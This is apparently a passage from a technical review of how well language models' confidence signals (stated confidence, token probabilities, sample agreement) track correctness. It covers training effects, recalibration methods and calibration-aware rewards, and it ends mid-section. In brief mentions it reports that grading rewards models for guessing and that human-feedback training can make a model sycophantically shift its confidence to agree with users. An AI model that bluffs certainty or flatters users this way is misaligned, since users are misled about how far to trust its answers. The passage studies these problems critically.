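In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence while training it with GRPO on mathematics problems whose answers were checked automatically. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to each question and compares their rewards. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, mean confidence rose from about .88 to above .98. The part of the calibration error due to overconfidence rose from .312 to .362, a smaller increase than that in confidence, presumably because accuracy also improved.

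Ma and colleagues also claim to prove that maximising correctness leads a model to put all its probability on a single solution. They prove only that such a model would earn the maximum reward. If a question has two correct solutions, a model that gives each a probability of .5 earns just as much. A model that always answers a question correctly should also be fully confident on it. Overconfidence appears when the model concentrates its probability in the same way on questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues address this separately, pointing out that a very confident model stays confident after small changes to a question, even if those changes make its answer wrong.

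A second proof shows that, under its assumptions, if a model is overconfident and its more confident replies tend to be more correct, training in the direction that raises accuracy fastest also tends to worsen calibration. The result applies to a single confidence value computed from the model's own probabilities. A model that states its confidence separately can improve its answers without raising its stated confidence.

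### Reinforcement learning with a proper score

Reinforcement learning does not have to make a model overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) rewarded models with the log-probability they gave to the observed outcome, which is a proper scoring rule. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The model wrote its probability as a percentage from 1 to 99, and the outcomes came from real experiments.

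| Training method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | .292 | .69 | .67 |
| GRPO without normalisation | .036 | .72 | .68 |
| RLOO | .040 | .72 | .68 |
| PPO | .038 | .72 | .67 |

Of the reinforcement learning methods PPO, RLOO and standard GRPO, only standard GRPO produced severe overconfidence. The cause was how GRPO scales rewards. After subtracting the average reward of a group of replies, it divides by the standard deviation of their rewards.

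Suppose the true chance of an effect is 80%, and the model samples predictions of 80% and 90%. If the effect occurs, the 90% prediction scores .12 higher. If it doesn't, the 90% prediction scores .69 lower. The 80% prediction therefore scores .04 higher on average, as a proper score requires. But when a group has only two replies, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better reply +1 and the worse one −1, however much their scores differ. The 90% prediction then gets +1 80% of the time and −1 20% of the time, so training favours it. Larger groups have a weaker version of the same bias.

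Bereket and Leskovec ran a simulation with 20 types of question. Standard GRPO pushed every prediction to the highest or lowest number available, while the other methods recovered the true frequencies. Removing the normalisation would not calibrate a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward, because under any method that reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one answer. Rewards can also target stated confidence directly to restore calibration.

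### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers another explanation, which is that most benchmarks developers use to compare models reward guessing. These benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, and a model that always guesses when unsure would rank above an otherwise identical model that never does. Of ten popular evaluations the paper examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false statements.

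The paper proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if the chance of being correct exceeds *t*, just as Ghosh and colleagues' penalty of 2 points made it pay only above two thirds. A target of .9 gives a penalty of 9 points. (For a target of .75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

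Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take up this argument and conclude that training will keep damaging calibration as long as developers don't measure it. They add that training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user.

The grading argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains less about the confidence signals. A benchmark that marks only the answer gives "Sydney" and "Sydney, but I'm only 20% sure" the same score, so it doesn't reward a false claim of certainty. The grading argument also can't explain the change in GPT-4's diagrams, because the four options did not include "I don't know". The concentration of probability better explains that change.

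In one of the paper's examples, its first author asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. It guessed instead of abstaining, but checking whether its samples agreed would have warned the user. The same check would have missed many of GPT-4.1's errors on graduate-level science questions, where most samples often agreed on the wrong answer.

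### Post-trained models that remain calibrated

The supervised version of Mistral-7B and the models that Bereket and Leskovec trained with a proper score show that models can remain calibrated after some kinds of post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) may offer an example in a widely used model. It tested GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of .96 were right 93% of the time, while the corresponding figure for GPT-3.5 was 55%. This is evidence that calibration can persist after post-training only if the GPT-4 model tested had been post-trained. Even then, the result covers one kind of question and mainly shows good calibration at high confidence.

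According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), the evidence consistently shows that base models are better calibrated than their instruction-tuned versions. But nearly all of this evidence comes from short-answer and multiple-choice questions, and from models whose developers released both versions or published their own comparison. In 2026, users of a closed model usually can't compare it with its base version, so they can only find out whether its confidence is calibrated by testing it on the kind of questions it will have to answer.

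## Which signal is most informative, and under what conditions?

Each of the three signals has performed best in at least one published comparison. The results differ partly because the studies used different models and questions and measured the signals differently. They are more consistent when grouped by type of task, although there is hardly any evidence for some types.

### Early comparisons

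*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) favoured stated confidence. The researchers tested five assistants trained on human feedback: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of them, so the researchers estimated the probability of an answer from ten samples. Their "label probability" is therefore sample agreement. The table gives the results for GPT-4. Its last two columns show the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better.

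| Questions | ECE, agreement | ECE, stated | ECE, stated with four guesses | Area, agreement | Area, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | .078 | .024 | .041 | .950 | .937 |
| SciQ | .219 | .201 | .056 | .820 | .843 |
| TruthfulQA | .445 | .350 | .198 | .462 | .622 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE on all three question sets, whether the model gave one guess or four. Results on ranking were mixed. Agreement had a slightly larger area under the curve on GPT-4's trivia answers, and a larger one on all three sets for Claude 1. The paper therefore supports stated confidence mainly for calibration, and more weakly for some models than for others.

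*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares the average log-probability of an answer's tokens with the model's statement that it is certain or uncertain. The token score was generally more accurate, and Kim and Kang, who reviewed such comparisons, cite an advantage on less common questions. However, Ni and colleagues needed labelled questions from the same domain to choose a threshold for the token score. A statement of "certain" or "uncertain" needs no threshold, so part of the advantage may come from the labels. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among samples did better than stated confidence.

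The names of the signals can also be misleading. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), "token probability" and "self-consistency" are both versions of stated confidence. The first is a confidence computed from the probabilities of the digits in the stated number, and the second is the average stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer.

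### How the prompt changes the comparison

Kim and Kang showed that the text before an answer can decide which signal looks better. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, which gave 20 combinations. They kept every answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they computed its token score:

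| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | .149 | .568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | .185 | .549 |
| A request for a short answer only | .562 | .722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer, which also asks for a probability | .732 | .757 |

The AUROC of stated confidence was .702 throughout. The token score therefore ranked the answers worse than stated confidence when computed after the bare question, and better when computed after the prompt that had produced the answers. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUROC and in 8 by ECE, counting only differences too large to be explained by sampling error. Token scores also shifted in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

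Most of the change came from the instruction to answer briefly. Asking for a probability as well made little difference to the ranking. The brevity instruction probably matters because a chat model tends to answer in a full sentence without it, so "Canberra" is an improbable first word in a reply about Australia's capital, even when the model's confidence in that answer is high. The score then reflects the model's style as well as its confidence.

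Average ECE was .31 after both the bare question and the full prompt, so it does not show the change. The token score was usually too low after the bare question, and its average was always too high after the full prompt. The better prompt for calibration depends on how often the model is right. Scores around .15 are close to the accuracy of a model that is right 20% of the time, and scores around .73 are close to that of a model that is right 80% of the time.

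These results explain part of the conflict between the early studies. Of the 15 methods Kim and Kang reviewed from 12 published comparisons, 11 fully specified the prompt used to measure probability or agreement. Six of those prompts didn't ask for confidence and five did, including Ni and colleagues'. But Kim and Kang didn't repeat the earlier experiments, and Tian and colleagues' sampled agreement has no token score to recompute. The simplest explanation for Tian and colleagues' different result is that they tested a different signal on different models.

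The prompt matters less when a model chooses a lettered option. In that format, changing the prompt shifted the AUROC comparison by .043 on average and never changed which signal was better. Both prompts asked for a letter, so neither allowed the model to begin with a sentence.

Someone deciding whether to show a model's own answer would naturally compute the token score after the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang tested this choice on a second set of answers, obtained by asking only for a short answer. The token score again ranked the answers best when computed after the prompt that had produced them, with an AUROC of .775.

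### Confidence in a supplied answer

A user may also want a model to rate an answer it didn't write. Kim and Kang tested this by replacing the model's answer with one they chose and having the model write only the probability.

The models' stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one that another model had given to the same question. Confidence was higher for the correct answer in 32% of pairs, equal in 46% and lower in 22%. With ties counted as half, the correct answer ranked higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Differences between questions therefore probably account for much of the AUROC of .702 on the models' own answers. Stated confidence may show that a question is easy without showing which answer is right. It was low for absurd answers, averaging only .183 when the answer given was the correct answer to a different question.

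Wording had a larger effect on confidence than correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the standard form got .114 more confidence than the first alternative on the list. On the same questions, the standard form got .074 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer, but the first alternative got .019 less than the wrong answer. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer .044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. The prompt did not identify the model's own answer, so the preference may simply reflect which answers the model treats as plausible.

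Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for anyone who compares stated confidence with token scores. It asks for:

- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer, and confirmation that the score and the label refer to that answer
- the full text before the answer when computing the token score, including the chat template
- the way of combining token probabilities
- the correctness rule and the answer format
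- a ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE, with the ECE estimator and its bins
- a confidence interval for the difference between the signals
- the source and exact wording of any supplied answer.

Of these choices, changing the prompt moved the ECE comparison the most, by .287. With the token score computed after the bare question, changing the correctness rule to exact match moved it by .181 on average, and changing how token probabilities are combined moved it by .054. Replacing the ECE estimator moved it by at most .027.

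### Comparisons since 2025

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. Each model gave a short explanation, chose an option and stated its confidence as a number. The prompt also included an instruction to hedge if uncertain. The researchers took three signals from each response: the stated confidence, the geometric mean of all its token probabilities, and a separate language model's rating of how confident the wording sounded with the number removed.

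On average, the wording rating's AUROC and ECE were about 10% better than those of the next-best signal. Tao and colleagues conclude that hedging language consistently beats the other two signals, but the results for individual models are less uniform. The table gives each measure in the order number / tokens / wording.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | .148 | .767 / .745 / .457 | .504 / .535 / .683 |
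| Llama-3.1-8B | .449 | .361 / .366 / .334 | .599 / .539 / .755 |
| GPT-4o | .726 | .208 / .125 / .194 | .706 / .646 / .728 |
| Grok-3 beta | .774 | .081 / .164 / .097 | .790 / .703 / .774 |
| GPT-4.1 | .791 | .176 / .074 / .166 | .748 / .684 / .748 |

The wording rating had its clearest advantage on weak models. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often failed to follow the instructions, and that the rating model gave such responses low confidence. Many of those responses were also wrong, so the rating could separate right from wrong answers even when the answering model had expressed no doubt. For GPT-4.1, the wording rating ranked the answers no better than the number did, and the token score had the lowest ECE. The researchers excluded 17% of responses on average because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence value.

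The token score in this study covers the explanation as well as the chosen letter, so it is a poor measure of the letter's probability. This may also explain why post-training improved all three signals in the Qwen3 models, even though most studies of answer probabilities have found that post-training harms calibration. Base models often ignore a requested format, which affects the probability of a long response more than that of a single letter.

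For the Qwen3 models, Tao and colleagues also drew ten more samples per question and measured how often they matched the original answer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this agreement was the best signal, with an AUROC of .817 and an ECE of .082. The best single-response results were an AUROC of .705, for wording, and an ECE of .149, for the token score. For the smallest model, wording did better, with an AUROC of .763 against .628 for agreement. Agreement is informative only if the model answers well enough that its errors vary more across samples than its correct answers do.

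*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* covered more kinds of question but only one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. It measured agreement as the average similarity between five samples. It also tested CoCoA, which combines the answer's probability with the answer's similarity to ten samples. The table gives AUROC.

| Questions | Stated | Token score | Agreement | CoCoA |
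|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | .646 | .673 | not reported | .687 |
| SQuAD (answer in a passage) | .573 | .836 | .758 | .844 |
| TriviaQA | .700 | .841 | .793 | .841 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | .548 | .838 | not reported | .786 |

The token score beat a single stated confidence on every dataset. On GSM8K, the model stated 98.8% confidence on average and was right 65% of the time. The comparison between the two methods isn't exact, because they used different prompts and scored different answers. On TriviaQA, for example, accuracy was 50% for the answers with stated confidence and 61% for those with token scores.

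*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also finds that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their token probabilities separates correct answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

### When the user replies

Most comparisons stop after one answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, of which it answered 59.5% correctly. Tran then sent a second message that either asked for the answer again, agreed with it, or called it wrong and proposed another. The table shows how the average of each signal changed after the second message.

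| Second message | Stated confidence | Token score | P(True) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please answer again" | −.10 | +.14 | +.01 | .570 |
| Agreement | −.10 | +.14 | .00 | .565 |
| Contradiction, with a false answer | −.17 | +.02 | −.26 | .445 |
| Contradiction, with the correct answer | −.15 | +.09 | .00 | .845 |

Asking the model again barely changed accuracy, but stated confidence fell and the token score rose. The token score probably rose because the conversation already contained the model's first answer, which made the same words easier to predict. When the user supplied the correct answer, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points while stated confidence fell. Neither signal's average tracked accuracy.

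The ranking of the signals also changed after the user proposed a false answer. On the first answers, the token score and P(True) both had an AUROC of .852, and stated confidence was close to chance at .564. After the user's message, P(True) was at .862, but the token score had dropped to .630 and stated confidence had risen to .729. The ECE of stated confidence also fell, from .497 to .375. Tran rightly doesn't call this better calibration, because average confidence was about .3 too low both before and after the message.

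P(True) remained informative partly because it dropped by .85 on average when the model switched from a correct answer to the user's false one. The model repeated the false answer but, when asked, rated it as untrue.

The exact pattern comes from one model and 200 questions, in an exploratory part of the study. The signals also diverged in four other models, but in different ways. For instance, the token score rose after a repeated question in three of them but not in Mistral-7B. A developer who wants to use confidence in a chatbot therefore has to test it on later turns as well as first answers.

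When a model repeats an answer within one conversation, that is very weak evidence that the answer is right, so asking again is a poor substitute for drawing new samples. Of 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice, it had corrected only two by the fifth turn.

### Reasoning models and combined signals

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final tokens is usually close to 1, which leaves stated confidence and agreement as the practical choices. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared these two signals on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used 17 sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. With several samples, stated confidence means the average over the samples that gave the majority answer. The combined score is

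$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{agreement}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average stated confidence})$$

The table gives AUROC, and each column heading includes the number of samples. The last two rows are individual question sets that did not follow the general pattern.

| Questions | Stated, 1 | Stated, 8 | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 8 | Combined, 2 | Combined, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | .713 | .814 | .706 | .794 | .842 | .884 |
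| Science and related subjects | .738 | .783 | .666 | .755 | .802 | .820 |
| Humanities and other subjects | .685 | .726 | .633 | .713 | .749 | .770 |
| AIME (mathematics) | .664 | .817 | .826 | .900 | .895 | .941 |
| Law | .574 | .594 | .614 | .668 | .654 | .681 |

On average, stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement did at the same number of samples, but agreement did better on AIME and law. The AIME result is imprecise because the set has only 60 problems, while the law set has 1,101 questions. In a separate test on gpt-oss-20b, agreement was less informative with long reasoning than with short answers, even when both used the same number of tokens. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

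Combining the signals helped more than drawing extra samples. In all three subject groups, the combined score with two samples beat either signal alone with eight. This is partly because two samples can give only two levels of agreement, 1 or .5, so agreement alone leaves many answers tied. If stated confidences lie between .80 and 1, the combined score is between .90 and 1 when the samples agree and between .65 and .75 when they don't. The combined score therefore ranks answers first by agreement, then by stated confidence.

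Extra samples improved agreement about as much in science as in mathematics, but they improved stated confidence and the combined score most in mathematics. Del and colleagues suggest this is because developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics. Tao and colleagues, who tested a wider range of models, found that AUROC was over 10% higher in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology.

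These gains concern ranking only, since Del and colleagues didn't measure calibration. A combined score can rank answers well and still be far too high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the average stated confidence of agreeing samples had an ECE of .176 on familiar kinds of task and .305 on unfamiliar ones, before any further training. A better confidence score also doesn't necessarily select better answers. In Althoubi's tests, weighting votes by confidence almost never changed the winning answer.

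### When a combination adds little

The way a method combines signals can make one of them irrelevant. CoCoA multiplies the answer's negative log-probability by its average dissimilarity to the other samples. If all the samples are the same, the dissimilarity and the estimated uncertainty are both close to zero, however improbable the answer. A unanimous error therefore gets nearly the highest possible confidence. In the tests on Llama 3.2 3B, CoCoA improved on the token score for passages and yes-or-no questions, left the ranking unchanged on trivia, and worsened it on mathematics. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* also describes a more cautious rule, which takes the larger of the two uncertainties. It would accept fewer answers, but a low probability could still keep the estimated uncertainty high when the samples agree.

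No formula can help much if the signals make the same mistakes. Suppose three signals each equal the true chance of being correct plus an error, that the errors all have the same variance, and that any two of them have correlation *ρ*. Averaging the signals multiplies the variance of the error by

$$\frac{1+2\rho}{3}$$

Averaging three signals with equal error variance reduces that variance by two thirds if their errors are independent, but by only 13% if each pair of errors has a correlation of .8. If all three signals are 20 percentage points too high, their average is also 20 points too high.

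The three signals from a model are likely to share errors because they depend on the same learned associations, so a misconception can raise all of them at once. Xu and colleagues averaged several signals, but many confident errors remained. In such cases, an outside signal, such as a search result, a calculation or a different model's answer, is more useful than another signal from the same model, provided that it doesn't share the misconception.

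### Choosing a signal for a task

The next table gives the best-supported choice for each type of task. Figures are AUROC unless marked otherwise.

| Task | Signal to try first | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Agreement | Tao and colleagues: .817 for Qwen3-32B, against .689 for a stated number | Moderate. One model family; Ding found many unanimous errors in GPT-4.1 |
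| Short factual answers | Token score, after the prompt that produced the answer | Kim and Kang: .757, against .702 for stated confidence | Good for small open models, **thin** for large closed ones |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | Agreement combined with stated confidence | Del and colleagues: .842 with two samples, against .713 for one stated confidence | Moderate. Three open models |
| Common misconceptions | None is dependable | Tian and colleagues: GPT-4's ECE was .350 for stated confidence and .445 for agreement | **Thin** for current models |
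| Ambiguous questions | None established | No direct comparison | **Very thin** |
| Long answers | Agreement on each claim | Farquhar and colleagues: better than P(True) over most of the range, on 150 claims | **Thin** |
| Multi-step tasks | None established | *Confident and Wrong*: coding agents repeated the same wrong fixes | **Very thin** |

There is little evidence on ambiguous questions because most benchmarks accept only one answer. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* notes that unclear phrasing adds uncertainty to BoolQ but doesn't score the unclear questions separately. Low agreement between samples on an ambiguous question could mean the model doesn't know the answer or has read the question in several reasonable ways. Asking the model which reading it used may be more useful than asking for a confidence percentage, though none of these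 comparisons tested that.

In multi-step tasks, the final result depends on many decisions, and each sample requires a full attempt. Sample agreement could still work where software can compare the results. But two different programs may both be correct, and two agents that make the same wrong fix will look reliable.

The choice also depends on what the user can get from the model and how much they can spend:

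| Signal | When it is informative | How it usually fails | Access and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Larger models and reasoning models, over questions of varied difficulty | High, round numbers; weak at comparing answers to one question | Text only; a few extra tokens |
| Token score | Short answers and option letters | Changes with prompt, length and wording; close to 1 after reasoning | Token probabilities; almost no extra computation |
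| Sample agreement | Answers that a program can compare, from a model whose errors vary | Unanimous errors; mistakes in grouping answers | Text only; one full response per sample, plus grouping |

Many closed models don't provide token probabilities, so token scores can't be used with them. Access to only some of the probabilities may not be enough either, because a multiple-choice score like the one in *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) requires the log-probability of every option label.

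The main obstacle to using agreement is the number of tokens it requires. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample, so eight samples could take 480,000 tokens for a single question. Most of the improvement came with the second sample, so someone with a closed reasoning model and a limited budget would do better to draw two samples, ask the model to state its confidence with each, and combine the results.

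## Can a miscalibrated signal be corrected, or used as it is?

If a signal ranks answers well but gives probabilities that are too high, recalibration is enough to correct it. Recalibration uses a large enough set of answers marked right or wrong to map each raw score to a probability. It can't improve a poor ranking, so developers who need a better one have to train the model differently or choose another signal. Some uses, such as deciding which answers to check first, don't need probabilities, so the raw scores can be used as they are.

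### Fitting a map from scores to probabilities

The simplest maps work on log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant *T*:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A stated confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Dividing the log-odds by 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives about 4.36 to 1, or 81%. The same calculation turns 90% into 75% and 60% into 55%. The divisor is called the temperature, *T*, and a tester chooses the value that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled answers. Kadavath and colleagues made this kind of correction when they applied a temperature of 2.5 to answer letters.

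Temperature scaling leaves 50% unchanged, so it can't lower a confidence from above 50% to below 50%, even when accuracy is that low. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving each mathematical conjecture and solved 10% of them. Even a very high temperature would only have lowered its forecasts to about 50%.

Platt scaling can correct this kind of error because it also adds a constant:

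$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

With *b* = 0 and *a* = 1/*T*, this is temperature scaling. For the conjectures, keeping *a* at 1 and setting *b* to −2.78 makes the expected number of successes match the nine the model achieved:

| Mean forecast | After the shift | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| .525 | .064 | .048 |
| .621 | .092 | .053 |
| .724 | .140 | .176 |
| .825 | .226 | .375 |
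| .900 | .358 | .000 |

The shift lowers ECE from .513 to about .04 and the Brier score from .351 to about .087. That Brier score is barely better than the .093 from always forecasting the overall success rate, because the shift removes nearly all the miscalibration but can't increase the resolution, which is small.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It looks for the map *m* that minimises

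$$\sum_i \left(m(s_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the raw score and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, on the condition that *m* never falls as the score rises. Wherever accuracy falls from one score to the next, the method merges the two groups. If a tester applied it to the five bands above, it would merge the top two, which together had three successes in nine attempts, and give both a probability of .33.

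Binning replaces each score with the observed accuracy in its bin:

$$m(s)=\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i\in b}y_i$$

Binning can fit any pattern in the data, including patterns due to chance. For example, it would give the single conjecture in the top band a probability of zero.

### Why recalibration cannot create discrimination

AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher score. If *f* is strictly increasing, then

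$$f(c^+)>f(c^-)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad c^+>c^-$$

and tied scores stay tied. Every pair therefore counts the same before and after the map, so AUROC does not change. The risk-coverage curve doesn't change either, because the same answers remain as the user drops the least confident. If a model states 95% on every answer, the best any of these maps can do is to replace 95% with the model's overall accuracy, which still doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

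Some recalibration methods can change how answers rank by confidence, because they don't apply a strictly increasing function to a single score. Isotonic regression can create ties, and binning can reverse the order of two bins. Temperature scaling can also reorder answers to different multiple-choice questions with three or more options. For example, one question's options might have probabilities of .50, .49 and .01, and another's .48, .26 and .26. A temperature of .5 changes the top probabilities to .51 and .63, so the second question now has the more confident answer.

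Fitting a separate calibration map for each topic can also raise AUROC. If a model always states 90% but is right on 95% of geography questions and 50% of law questions, the maps would change its stated confidence to 95% for geography and 50% for law. The improvement comes from knowing the topic, and answers within each topic remain tied.

### How many labels a map needs

A correction that only moves all the scores up or down together needs about as many labelled answers as estimating accuracy does, which is about 250 for the five-point precision described earlier. Correcting ten bins separately would need ten times as many.

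The number needed to fit a slope depends on how widely the scores vary. If *v* is the variance of the log-odds and accuracy is close to *q* throughout, the standard error of the slope is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)\,v}}$$

The slope of a correction is hard to estimate for stated confidence, because models use so few values. Suppose a model states 90% on half its answers and 95% on the rest, and is right about 80% of the time. The log-odds of its stated confidence then have a variance of about .14, so a slope estimated from 250 answers has a standard error of about .42. With an error that large, we can't reliably distinguish a slope of 1, which changes nothing, from a slope of .5, which turns 95% into 81%. Reducing the error to .1 would take about 4,500 answers. A token score whose log-odds had a variance of 1 would need about 625 answers for the same precision.

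A tester has to judge the map on answers that were not used to fit it. If 100 answers had 100 different scores and each got its own bin, the map would return 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. That would give a perfect Brier score on those answers but no evidence of how the map performs on new ones. Ghosh and colleagues' original values for their confidence labels had a milder form of this fault. The tester should also split the data by question, because a second sample from a question in the fitting set is not independent evidence. The test answers should otherwise come from the same model version and prompt, and be graded by the same correctness rule.

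### Rewarding calibrated answers

Developers can instead train a model to state better-calibrated numbers in the first place. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the usual reward for a correct answer with a Brier penalty on the stated confidence *q*:

$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

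$$p^2-(p-q)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states *q* = *p*, so stating the true probability of being correct maximizes the average reward for any given answer. That reward is *p*², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct gets an average reward of .36 if the model states 60% and about .24 if it states 95%. An answer with a 40% chance gets at most .16 on average.

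The reward needs both the bonus for correctness and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it would bring back this problem even with the bonus. An honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct would then earn less than a deliberate mistake.

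Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these from two thirds of the questions. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and stated a confidence. The table compares it with the original model, with a model given ordinary training on correctness, and with a second model trained to judge the correctness-trained model's answers. Each cell gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE.

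| Training | HotpotQA | Six other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / .54 / .53 | 53.3% / .54 / .40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% / .50 / .37 | 53.9% / .50 / .46 |
| Correctness reward, separate judge | 63.0% / .66 / .07 | 53.9% / .58 / .24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% / .69 / .03 | 56.2% / .68 / .21 |

Adding the Brier penalty to the reward greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA and barely reduced accuracy. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the model trained with the penalty had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only .09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from .37 to .34.

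The main results do not compare trained confidence with recalibrated token probability. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of .72, higher than that of any trained confidence in the table, but an ECE of .36. Recalibration could have corrected the overall level of these probabilities with far less computation than training a model. The trained confidence had a clearer advantage on the other question sets, where the average token probability had an AUROC of .60.

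### Giving the model low numbers to learn from

Reinforcement learning can improve only the confidence values that a model actually tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) found that three models stated less than 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. If the model states a value with probability $\pi_i$, the strength of the update for that value is

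$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $u_i$ is the value's expected reward and *J* is the average over all values. A value that the model states once in a thousand responses therefore gets very little reinforcement, even when it is the right one. After training Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, the researchers found that its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

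CalibSFT, a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning, is meant to correct miscalibration. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the success rate on the question and the correctness of that response (0 or 1). If 30 of the 50 were correct, the correct ones got a target of .80 and the wrong ones .30, so the average target was still .60, the success rate. Because 61% of the targets were 0 or 1, they drew equal numbers of responses for each target value. They trained the model to state the target confidence for all the responses, but to imitate the reasoning of only the correct ones.

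The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The model was trained on mathematics, so the eight mathematics sets are in-distribution and the eight general-question sets are out-of-distribution. Each cell again gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE.

| Training | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% / .719 / .344 | 45.4% / .657 / .469 |
| Correctness reward | 64.2% / .732 / .315 | 43.9% / .642 / .515 |
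| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% / .799 / .142 | 46.4% / .612 / .255 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 65.3% / .824 / .145 | 44.0% / .694 / .312 |
| CalibSFT, then that reward | 67.2% / .863 / .086 | 45.7% / .713 / .182 |

CalibSFT alone lowered both ECE and AUROC on the general questions, so the model's confidence was closer to its accuracy but worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Adding reinforcement learning gave the best results on both groups of questions. The combination also improved AUROC and ECE with four other confidence rewards, and for a small Gemma 4 model.

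The paper attributes the limits of reinforcement learning to the narrow range of confidence values the model starts with, and the improvements from CalibSFT support this. But the paper's claim that the reward only moves confidence between a few dominant values is too strong. AUROC did not rise during the training run the researchers tracked, but in the final tests on mathematics it was .824, compared with .719 for the untrained model.

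### A preregistered failure

The need for examples of low confidence also explains a failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested whether a model could learn from repeated samples to state an informative confidence in a single response. The researcher preregistered the plan, filing it publicly before collecting the results.

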